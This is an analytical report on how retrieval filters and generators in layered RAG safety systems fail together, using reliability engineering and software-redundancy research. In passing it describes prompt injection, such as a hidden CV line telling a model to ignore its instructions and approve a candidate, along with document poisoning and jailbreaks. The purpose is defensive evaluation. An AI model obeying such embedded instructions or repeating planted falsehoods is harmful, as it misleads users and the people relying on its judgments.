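# Correlated Failure Between Retrieval Filters and Generators in Layered AI Safety Systems

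## How a retrieval filter and a generator work together

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Meta AI introduced the design in 2020, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) describes the weaknesses it addresses. A language model working alone relies on what it learned in training, so its knowledge goes out of date, and it sometimes fills gaps with invented facts. Fetched documents help with both problems, but they also make the answer depend on what the search returns.

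Some developers place an evidence filter between the search and the generator, the model that writes the answer. The filter selects which of the fetched documents the generator receives. An easy way to build one is to train it on the generator's own judgments, but it is far from clear that such a filter will stop the documents that fool the generator.

### One question, from search to answer

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy as an example from a public test collection on health misinformation.

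Before anyone asks the system a question, the developer cuts the document collection into short passages and indexes them. This step can lose answers. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) cut texts into pieces of 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and discarded the shortest pieces. This lost the answers to 23 of 500 test questions. With pieces of 140 tokens, only 3 were lost.

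The search component then compares the question with the passages. Some search methods match keywords, while others turn the question and passages into lists of numbers and look for the passages closest to the question. The full design proposed for complicated questions in *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) uses both methods, merges the two rankings and keeps the top five passages. The scores measure how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true or even whether it uses a word in the intended sense. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a query about whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages on the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

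That was an extreme case of a common problem. Medical annotators reviewed the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions and found that only 21.8% of the passages contained information needed for an adequate answer. For 31% of the questions, none did. When GPT-4o was given these passages, the share of its answers free of factual errors dropped from 68% to 62%. Retrieving more passages does not solve this. When Muthyam increased the number of passages from two to five, the search found the right source 83% of the time, up from 73%, but answer quality peaked at three passages and then fell. The generator in that test was small and could take little input, so the exact peak probably doesn't apply to large models.

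In the pipeline of Kim and colleagues, an evidence filter takes the question and one passage at a time and decides whether the passage contains supporting evidence. It works through the top 256 passages and sends the highest-ranked ones it accepts to the generator. If it accepts none, the generator answers without documents. FAIR-RAG follows its filter with a sufficiency check that lists the facts the question requires, looks for gaps and sends the system back to search if it finds any, for at most three rounds. Both filters judge relevance, so a confident, well-written page with the wrong answer about zinc can pass.

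The generator receives a single stretch of text. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) describe a template that joins an instruction, the documents and the question, in that order. The generator cannot see what the filter removed. The instruction is often to use only the supplied documents, which helps prevent invention but is bad advice when a document is false.

The last step is to check the finished answer. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes an output check that treats each document as a premise and tests whether the answer follows from it. This test can catch an invented claim, but on its own it will pass an answer that accurately repeats a false page, since that answer does follow from the page. The system therefore also screens documents for signs of poisoning (text that an attacker planted to steer the answer) before they reach the generator.

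### Three ways a document can do damage

A false document can make a generator much less accurate. Amirshahi and colleagues gave models a health question together with a single document. On general health questions in neutral wording, GPT-5 gave the medically correct answer 81.6% of the time with no document, 98.7% with a helpful one and 43.4% with a harmful one. With a deliberately false document written by a language model, it was correct only 2.6% of the time. On questions about COVID-19, GPT-5 was correct 80.2% of the time with a harmful document, perhaps because developers had trained their models heavily on that topic.

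An accurate document can also be dangerous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, collected harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and put them to five open models with and without the relevant page. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the correct harmful answer to 15.9% of the questions without the page and 82.9% with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 6.4% and 41.3%. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when they had the page. A filter that selects for relevance makes this worse because it picks the page that answers the harmful question.

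A retrieved document can also contain instructions to the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. This may work because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. A filter that is itself a language model also reads the hidden line, before the generator does, and may follow it.

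The same three terms describe failures with each kind of document. A miss occurs when a layer lets through something it should have stopped, and a false block occurs when a layer stops something it should have let through. A joint failure occurs when the filter passes a bad document and the generator then gives a wrong or harmful answer because of it.

| Hazard | Miss by the filter | False block by the filter | Joint failure |
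|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Passes a page with a wrong claim about zinc | Removes a sound study because its finding is unfamiliar | The assistant repeats the wrong claim to a pregnant reader |
| Harmful content | Passes a page on explosives to someone who wants to build a bomb | Removes a chemistry page that a student needs | The generator turns the page into instructions |
| Instructions aimed at the model | Passes the CV with the hidden order | Removes a security manual that quotes such an order | The generator obeys and recommends the applicant |

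A developer can cut misses by making the filter stricter, but false blocks then rise, which can make answers less complete. In the medical study, when the search failed to retrieve support for an essential fact, Llama-3.1-8B covered that fact less well than it did with no documents at all (a completeness score of 39.4%, against 46.7%). A filter that removes the one useful page could plausibly have the same effect. Every filter faces this trade-off. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) tested a filter that keeps answer-supporting passages. It favoured passages that humans also recognised as useful, but did not separate them cleanly from the rest.

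### A filter that learns from the generator

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or scores of another, the teacher. To distil an evidence filter, a developer gives the generator many questions, each paired with a document, and records its verdict on each pair. A smaller model then learns to predict those verdicts. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) instead trains a selector to choose the evidence with which the generator performs best. This selector also learns from the generator's behaviour, though it doesn't copy verdicts.

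Using a small model as the filter saves time and money, because a filter that reads 256 passages for each question has to run 256 times before the generator starts writing.

Training a filter to copy a larger model's verdicts also removes the need for hand labelling. Kim and colleagues instead trained their filter on 3,200 question-passage pairs, based on 30,784 judgments by medical students, who compared every passage with every essential fact. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false blocks and is 1 for a perfect filter. The trained filter scored 0.623, compared with 0.521 for the same small model without the training and 0.442 for GPT-4o with only a prompt. A filter trained to copy GPT-4o's verdicts on this task would therefore have learned from the lowest-scoring of the three.

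Some systems use no student model. In the main comparison tests of FAIR-RAG, one Llama model both filtered the evidence and wrote the answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, which documents a widely available safety toolkit, includes "self-checking" safeguards that prompt a language model to check inputs, outputs or facts. When the application's own model does this checking, the same model is both checker and generator, with a different prompt for each role.

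A filter that learned from the generator may not catch the generator's mistakes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a February 2026 account of a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes a hospital discharge note to which researchers had added false advice that patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. Several models accepted it as ordinary medical guidance. The researchers concluded that confident clinical wording influenced the models more than correctness did. Suppose a generator with this weakness grades the documents used to train the filter. It marks the cold-milk note as good evidence, and the filter learns to pass notes like it. When a search later finds such a note, the filter lets it through and the generator repeats the false advice.

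The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how often the filter and generator fail together. Judging one passage with a yes or no is a different task from writing an answer based on five passages, and a model may detect a problem in one task that it misses in the other. A distilled filter also copies its generator imperfectly, and some of the differences could be improvements. A direct test would pair the same generator with a filter distilled from it and then with an independently trained one, and count the joint failures in each case. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the evidence has to come from related measurements and from fields where the problem arose earlier.

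### A thousand misleading documents

A health-information assistant might have an evidence filter in front of its generator. Suppose its search returns 1,000 misleading documents, each in response to a user's question, and the filter wrongly passes 100 of them. If the generator saw all 1,000, 100 of them would cause it to give a wrong answer. Each layer alone therefore fails on 10% of the documents.

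Those two figures leave open how many documents beat both layers. Call that number J.

| | Generator would answer wrongly | Generator would answer correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes the document | J (joint failure) | 100 − J (the generator resists) | 100 |
| Filter blocks the document | 100 − J (the filter prevents an error) | 800 + J (the block was unnecessary) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

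Only the J documents in the top left cell harm a user. J can be anything from 0 to 100, and would be about 10 if the two layers failed independently. At J = 100, the filter still blocks 900 misleading documents, which looks excellent, but the generator would have resisted all of them anyway, so users get as many wrong answers as they would with no filter. At J = 0, a filter with the same 90% block rate prevents every error.

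An evaluator cannot use a running system's logs to determine which of these situations holds, because the generator never reads the 900 blocked documents. To find out how those documents divide between the two lower cells, the evaluator has to run the generator on them too.

The 10% rates keep the arithmetic easy but make the generator look too reliable. In tests by Amirshahi and colleagues, GPT-5 failed to take the correct side for 56.6% of the harmful documents on general health questions. The documents did not cause all of these failures, since GPT-5 also failed on 18.4% of the questions when given no document. Newer models may well do better.

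### What layering assumes

Stacking safeguards, which security engineers call defence in depth, is standard advice for RAG. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, argues that no single mechanism is enough because leaks and manipulation can happen at any stage. It recommends safeguards on the query, the search, the assembly of documents, the generator's answer and the system as a whole. Commercial tools also use layered checks. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists checks on user input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and output, and notes that input and output checks are the most common.

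There is a strong case for covering every stage, because some attacks are visible at only one. The survey describes attacks in which each document looks harmless on its own and the damage comes from how the system packs them together. A filter that reads one passage at a time is unlikely to catch these attacks, regardless of who trained it.

But knowing which stages the safeguards cover doesn't tell us much about how much a second layer adds when both layers must judge the same document. The usual way to estimate this is to multiply the layers' miss rates, so if each layer stops 90% of what reaches it, 1% gets through both. This assumes that a document that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to fool the generator. The assumption may be roughly right for two safeguards that read different text and look for different signs. It is less likely to hold for a distilled filter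 and its generator, because both read the same page and the filter learned from the generator what a trustworthy page looks like.

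## The probability that both layers fail

The product rule estimates the joint failure rate by multiplying the two layers' miss rates. Its error depends on those rates and one other number, the correlation between the layers' failures. In the example of 1,000 misleading documents, let p₁ be the share that the filter wrongly passes and p₂ the share that would make the generator answer wrongly if it read them. Both are 0.1, so the product rule predicts that both layers fail on 10 documents, or 1%.

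Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, state the rule for any number of AI safeguards. In their example, which uses invented rates, a model refuses 60% of users' attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 6% of attempts (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) get through. They warn that the rule fails when layers share a weakness. Two classifiers that both read Telugu poorly, for instance, will miss the same Telugu attacks. They don't estimate how large the error could be.

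### An exact formula

Each document gets two scores. Score A is 1 if the filter passes the document and 0 if it blocks it. Score B is 1 if the generator would answer wrongly when given the document and 0 otherwise. A × B is 1 only when both layers fail, so its average over all documents is the joint failure rate.

The covariance of A and B is the average of A × B minus the product of their separate averages, p₁p₂. The failure correlation, φ, is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of A and B. A yes-or-no score with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so rearranging gives:

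joint rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to analyse defences against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The identity holds whatever the cause of the correlation. In the running example, the square root equals 0.09.

| φ | Joint failures per 1,000 documents | Wrong answers the filter prevents | Chance that a document which passed the filter fools the generator |
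|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.43 | 49 | 51 | 49% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The value 0.43 is realistic for some pairs of AI checkers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models as judges of 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%, which gives a φ of about 0.43. These judges reviewed actions, not retrieved documents, so the result only suggests what φ might be for a filter and its generator.

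At φ = 0.43, the filter still prevents about half of the wrong answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer but doesn't remove it, provided that layer blocks something the other lets through. Still, a developer who relied on the product rule would expect 10 wrong answers and get 49.

The product rule's relative error grows as the layers become more reliable. If each layer failed on only 1% of documents, the rule would predict a joint failure rate of 0.01%. With φ still at 0.43, the true rate would be about 0.44%, or 44 times the prediction, compared with about five times in the running example.

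### Why unequal failure rates limit φ

φ can reach 1 only if both layers fail equally often. Suppose that the filter still passes 100 documents but the generator would answer wrongly on 500, which is closer to what Amirshahi and colleagues found for GPT-5. In the worst case, all 100 documents that pass the filter are among those 500. Then J is 100 and the overlap is as large as it can be, yet φ is only 0.33.

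When p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is:

maximum φ = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁)))

A φ of 0.33 can therefore mean complete overlap for one pair of layers and moderate overlap for another. Yang reports both φ and its ratio to this maximum, which makes pairs easier to compare. The beta factor from reliability engineering and Yang's count of "multiplication-equivalent layers" also measure dependence, but they too need to be reported with each layer's failure rate.

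The example with 500 errors also shows that correlation matters less when the generator is easy to fool. Independence would give 50 joint failures and complete overlap gives 100, so the product rule underestimates joint failures by at most a factor of two. Even with complete overlap, the filter prevents 400 of the 500 wrong answers. Correlation can remove most of a filter's benefit only when the generator would have resisted most of the documents anyway.

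### Some documents are harder than others

Two layers can fail together even if nobody trained either one on the other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA study of software for critical uses such as flight control, explained why. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then having the programs vote on each result. They hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

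Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programs that teams might write for a job. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. If a developer picks two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

joint rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

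The product rule gives the squared average as the probability that both programs fail. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so separately written programs will almost always fail together more often than the rule predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under conditions that vary. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, which is higher than 0.25 because the coins share the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

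Even when failure rates are low, the product rule can greatly underestimate how often two programs fail together, because the error depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly. The remaining 1% range from fairly easy to very hard. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. The product rule predicts that a pair will fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the true rate is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

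The same calculation works for misleading documents. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are hard, perhaps because they imitate clinical guidance well. Each hard document fools each layer with probability 0.7, and each of the other 900 does so with probability 1/30. For any given document, the layers fail independently.

| Documents | Number | Filter passes | Generator would answer wrongly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
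| Hard | 100 | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Each layer still fails on 10% of documents, but both fail together on 5%, and φ is about 0.44. The product rule holds within each row but not for the total. When the filter passes a misleading document, the chance that the document is hard rises from 10% to 70%, and the generator is most likely to fail on hard documents.

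Adding more layers of the same kind doesn't help much. With a third layer that tends to miss the same documents, about 34 documents would still get through all three, compared with one under the product rule.

### When each layer has its own hard documents

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams build in different ways, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each way of building has its own difficulty function, θ₁ for one and θ₂ for the other. The joint rate becomes:

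joint rate = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that defeat one program tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

In a variation of the document example, 100 documents are hard only for the filter and a different 100 are hard only for the generator. Hard documents still make the relevant layer fail with probability 0.7, and all other failure probabilities are 1/30, so each layer still fails on 10% of documents. Each group of hard documents now produces about 2.3 joint failures on average, and the remaining 800 produce about 0.9. The joint failure rate is about 0.56%, just over half of what the product rule predicts.

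A small overlap removes this advantage. If 10 of the filter's 100 hard documents are also hard for the generator, the joint rate is back at 1%. If 50 are, the rate is about 2.8%.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. But they expect different methods to give at least somewhat different difficulty functions, which makes the original Eckhardt–Lee model pessimistic for separately built components. For evidence filters, this is a reason to try training data that doesn't come from the generator, such as the medical students' judgments that Kim and colleagues used. This doesn't guarantee different mistakes, though, because people and models may find the same documents convincing.

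A developer also has to consider how good each filter is on its own. In the running example, a filter that misses half of all misleading documents but fails independently of the generator allows 50 joint failures, the same number as the filter in the shared-difficulty example, which misses only 10%. So a much weaker filter can be equally useful if its mistakes differ enough from the generator's, but a filter that misses nearly everything is of little use however different its mistakes are.

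*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the equation to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks on a network. It recommends measuring failure rates separately for each type of attack and choosing layers that are strong where the others are weak. This can guarantee an upper limit on how often both layers fail, even if the evaluator doesn't know how their failures overlap within a type, because both layers cannot fail more often than the better one does.

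Suppose the evaluator in the last example could identify the three groups of documents. In each group, the better layer fails on 1/30 of the documents, so there can be at most 33 joint failures. The overall 10% failure rates alone would only guarantee a maximum of 100.

These averages all depend on the mix of documents, which an attacker can change. If the same documents are hard for both layers, an attacker who learns to write only that kind will succeed 49% of the time, not 5%. If each layer has its own hard documents, the attacker's success rate is at most 2.3% for any group in the example.

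### What a distilled filter could add

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the two components fail independently on any given input. This assumption may be wrong for a filter distilled from the generator, which could have copied some of its mistakes. In that case, the fact that some inputs are hard for both components would explain only part of the overlap in their failures.

Littlewood and colleagues show how to split the excess over the product rule into two parts for a specific pair of programs. The evaluator sorts inputs into classes and measures how often both programs fail in each one. Some of the excess comes from differences between classes, because both programs do worse on the hard ones, and the rest comes from overlapping failures within classes.

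In the earlier example of 100 hard and 900 ordinary documents, if distillation raised joint failures from 49 to 60 among the hard documents and from 1 to 10 among the ordinary ones, without changing either layer's failure rate in either group, the total would be 70 and φ would be 0.67. Of these 70 joint failures, the product rule predicts 10, shared difficulty adds 40, and the additional overlap within each group adds 20.

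Only those last 20 would disappear if the developer switched to an equally accurate filter that failed independently of the generator within each group. A high φ between a generator and its distilled filter is therefore weak evidence that distillation caused the problem, because an independently trained filter might have a φ of 0.44 with the same generator. Comparing the φ values of the two filters, ideally at the same miss rate, would be more informative.

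Sorting the documents into finer classes could change the split. Some of what looks like copied error within the "ordinary" group may come from a few documents that are hard for any model. The evaluator can separate the causes only as well as the classes capture difficulty.

Fixing the layers can also change how much their failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. A developer who retrains both the filter and the generator on the same list of known bad documents could face the same trade-off. Both layers would probably improve, but a document that still caused one to fail might be more likely than before to cause the other to fail too.

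### Measuring the generator with the filter off

All these calculations need p₂, which a running system's logs cannot supply.

Suppose the logs record 100 misleading documents passing the filter and 49 wrong answers. These counts fit the running example at φ = 0.43, where the generator would have failed on 100 of the original 1,000 documents and the filter prevented 51 wrong answers. They also fit a system with independent layers, where the generator would have failed on 490 of the 1,000 and the filter prevented 441 wrong answers. The filter prevented more than eight times as many wrong answers in the second system, even though the logs are identical.

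To tell these apart, an evaluator can record the filter's verdict on every document without removing any, so that the generator answers with each document present. The generator should also answer each question with no document, since a document didn't cause an answer that is wrong both with and without it. The evaluator can then match the generator's failures to the filter's verdicts to fill in all four cells of the table.

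This works well when the generator reads one document at a time. In practice it usually reads several, and removing one can change how it uses the others.

Suppose a search about zinc and pregnancy returns a false page and a sound study. Without a filter, the generator receives both, detects that they disagree, and answers correctly. If a filter blocks the study and passes the false page, the generator repeats the false claim. A filter can also help the system avoid an error despite missing a false page. If two false pages mislead the generator only when they appear together, blocking either one prevents the error.

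In such cases the evaluator should count questions, each with its full set of retrieved documents. Suppose the generator answers 100 of 1,000 questions wrongly with the filter off. Turning the filter on corrects 60 of those answers but spoils 15 that had been right, leaving 55 wrong answers. The formula for φ would miss the 15 new errors, because they occur only after the filter changes what the generator reads.

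Alotaibi and Ahmed point out the same limit for jailbreak defences. The identity describes two layers that judge the same input in parallel, but a deployed system runs its layers in sequence, and one layer may change what the next receives. They therefore treat a test of the assembled system as one of three separate measurements. Their safeguards didn't select documents, but the same reasoning applies to a retrieval filter, which is meant to change the generator's input. An evaluator needs a run with the filter off to find out how the failures overlap, and a run with it on to find out how many wrong answers users will get.

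Darapaneni and colleagues propose a way to trace a wrong answer to the search or the generator. The evaluator attributes the error to the search if the retrieved text lacked the information the answer needed, and to the generator if the text had that information but the answer doesn't follow from it. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers, this rule identified the planted cause 91% of the time.

The rule is less helpful with false documents. If the retrieved text includes both the sound study and the false page, an answer the generator bases on the false page passes both checks. Under the rule, a person would then look for a mistake in the reference answer or the checker. Comparing the results with and without the false page would point more directly to the cause.

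### False blocks add up

A misleading document does harm only if every layer misses it, but a useful one can be lost at any layer. Suppose the filter removes 5% of useful documents and the generator ignores or refuses to use 5%. If these errors are independent, the system loses 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, of the useful documents. In an illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, adding input and output checks causes the system to block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

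Correlation weakens protection, but it also reduces the loss of useful documents. If the filter and the generator reject exactly the same useful documents, the total loss is only 5%. A distilled filter often makes the decision the generator would have made anyway, so it adds little protection but might also lose few additional useful documents. A more independent filter is likely to catch more of the generator's mistakes but also to remove useful documents that the generator would have used well.

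Adding up separate error rates can still underestimate how often the whole system refuses harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the false-refusal rates of their individual layers, they got 60%, but the assembled system wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests. Their system had seven safeguards, which is unusually many, so the 83% figure is weak evidence about a single evidence filter. But the gap shows that evaluators should also measure false blocks on the complete system.

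A retrieval filter can remove a useful document without harming the answer. If three pages contain the same fact and the filter blocks one, the generator can still use the other two. But if only one page contains the fact, blocking that page by mistake may be enough to spoil the answer. The share of useful documents removed is therefore a poor substitute for checking the final answers.

### How many test cases are enough

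Joint failures may be rare, so a small test can easily find none. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 misleading documents and sees no joint failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the joint failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

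In the running example, the product rule predicts a joint failure rate of 1%. A test of 300 documents with no joint failures therefore cannot show that the layers do better than independent ones. It is strong evidence against a φ of 0.43, which would produce about 15 joint failures in that many documents.

Testing more reliable layers takes many more documents. If each layer fails on 1% of documents, the product rule predicts one joint failure in 10,000 documents. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 documents with no joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar calculation for critical software, where 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 test cases with no failures.

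The evaluator can save money by running the filter first. Both layers can fail only on documents the filter passes, so the evaluator can count every joint failure by running the generator on those documents alone. If the filter misses 10% of misleading documents, a test of 10,000 needs about 1,000 generator runs. If none produces a joint failure, the joint failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Estimating φ also requires the generator's failure rate on blocked documents, which the evaluator can estimate from a random sample of them.

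This shortcut works when each test presents one document. With several documents at a time, the filter can cause errors by removing a useful document, so the evaluator has to run the generator on the filtered set for every question.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are drawn independently from the documents the system will process. Three hundred rewordings of ten false claims don't meet that condition. If both layers happen to detect those ten claims, the system may pass all 300 tests, but the evaluator will have learned little about whether it would detect other false claims.

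## Common-cause failures in nuclear plants and redundant software

Nuclear plants keep spare pumps, valves and generators so that one failure doesn't disable a safety system. But a single cause can disable both the original and the spare, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Regulators have recorded these failures for decades. Experiments on redundant software offer a closer analogy to language models than pumps do, because programs fail from mistakes in how people built them, never from wear.

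### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failure uses one number, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. If each of two components fails with probability p, then:

joint rate = βp + ((1−β)p)²

Here βp is the probability that a shared cause disables both components, and the squared term is the probability that they fail separately at the same time. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes disable both components about 1 time in 10,000. If all failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in a million, so a β of 10% makes joint failures about 100 times more common.

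As with a fixed φ, assuming independence underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as the components improve. If β stays the same, making both components ten times more reliable makes joint failures only about ten times rarer, rather than the 100 times expected if they failed independently.

When failures are rare, β is almost equal to φ for two equally reliable components. In the running example, where each layer fails on 10% of misleading documents, a β of about 0.46 gives the same 49 joint failures as a φ of 0.43.

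The model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, which is too pessimistic if the cause often disables only two out of three. Nuclear analysts therefore mostly use more detailed models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a separate "alpha factor" for each possible number of failed components. For example, α₂ is the share of failure events in which exactly two components fail from the same cause.

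### Counting shared causes in nuclear plants

Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998) estimated these shares for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, using failure reports filed between 1980 and 1995. They counted an event as common-cause only if at least two components failed or degraded, close enough together in time to threaten the safety function, and from a single cause that could affect them all. Two analysts reviewed each event, and a risk analyst and an outside expert then checked the results.

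Their data on batteries that failed to supply power, for example, contained 257 independent failures and 12 common-cause events. In many common-cause events, one component is only degraded or the link between the failures is uncertain. The analysts gave such events less weight and rescaled all the counts to a pair of batteries. This left the equivalent of 158.2 single failures and 1.6 double failures, so β was 1.6 / 159.8, or about 0.01. The calculation assumes that staff test the two batteries at different times. If they test both together, the same counts imply a β of about 0.02.

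*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports alpha factors, which equal β for a pair under the same testing assumption.

| Pair of components | Period of the data | Share of failures from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators that fail to start | 1980–1995 | 0.031 |
| Emergency diesel generators that stop running | 1980–1995 | 0.040 |
| Standby liquid control pumps that fail to start | 1980–1995 | 0.098 |
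| All component types, generic estimate | 1991–2005 | 0.04 |
| All component types, generic estimate | 1997–2015 | 0.02 |
| Water intake screens that clog in extreme conditions | 2006–2020 | 0.153 |

The intake screens have the highest value because debris in the water reaches all of them at once. Ma and colleagues found more generally that, for environmental causes such as debris, heat or chemical reactions, the shared portion was about two to three times the generic figure. An evidence filter and its generator resemble the screens because every document that passes the filter also reaches the generator.

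Even the highest of these values may be too low for AI components. Hardware often fails through physical wear, which need not affect two machines at the same time. The NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of redundant hardware therefore doesn't show that redundant software will work as well. Like other software, language models don't wear out. If a page gets past a filter because of something the filter learned, it will probably get past it again.

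Marshall and colleagues found that most common-cause events in nuclear plants came to light during inspections and tests, not emergencies. Typically, staff found a defect in one component, checked its partner and found the same defect there. AI developers can apply this practice directly by running the generator on a false document that passed the filter, even if no user has yet received a wrong answer.

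### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

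Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different set of tests for each version, because a single set might have removed the mistakes that several versions shared. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared each version's 241 outputs per input with those of a separate, heavily tested program, counting any difference as a failure.

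The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. If failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on only 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

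The published counts also allow a rough comparison with β. On average, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, and just under 2% of one version's failures coincided with the other's. This share is close to the recent generic figure for nuclear components. Joint failures were still more than 30 times as common as independence predicts, which is about 0.4 per million inputs.

Some pairs failed together much more often than average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8, while many other versions would have caught all 323 failures. A developer who puts one filter in front of one generator has a single pair, and an average over many pairs may understate that pair's risk of joint failure.

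About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. For example, some programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle at one point and tested whether it was zero, forgetting that the angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two. The specification didn't cause this mistake. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the idea behind the Eckhardt–Lee model. They also suggested that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

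### The criticisms and the reply

The result angered some supporters of multi-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

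In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the six-version study had compared faults in the code but had not tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as happened in their own experiment, so counting identical faults can miss much of the overlap in failures.

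They also answered the criticism about discipline. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs. The NASA study, which used 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The reply is persuasive on the narrow point that nobody had shown that a stricter process produces independent failures. It was still unknown whether a stricter process could reduce the overlap in failures. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, and they stressed that their result might not extend to others.

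Knight and Leveson did not claim that redundancy was useless. When three of their versions voted on each output, the average failure rate fell about 17-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.00004. In the NASA study, it fell 30-fold, from 0.006 to 0.0002. These are large improvements, but if the versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million inputs instead of 40 times.

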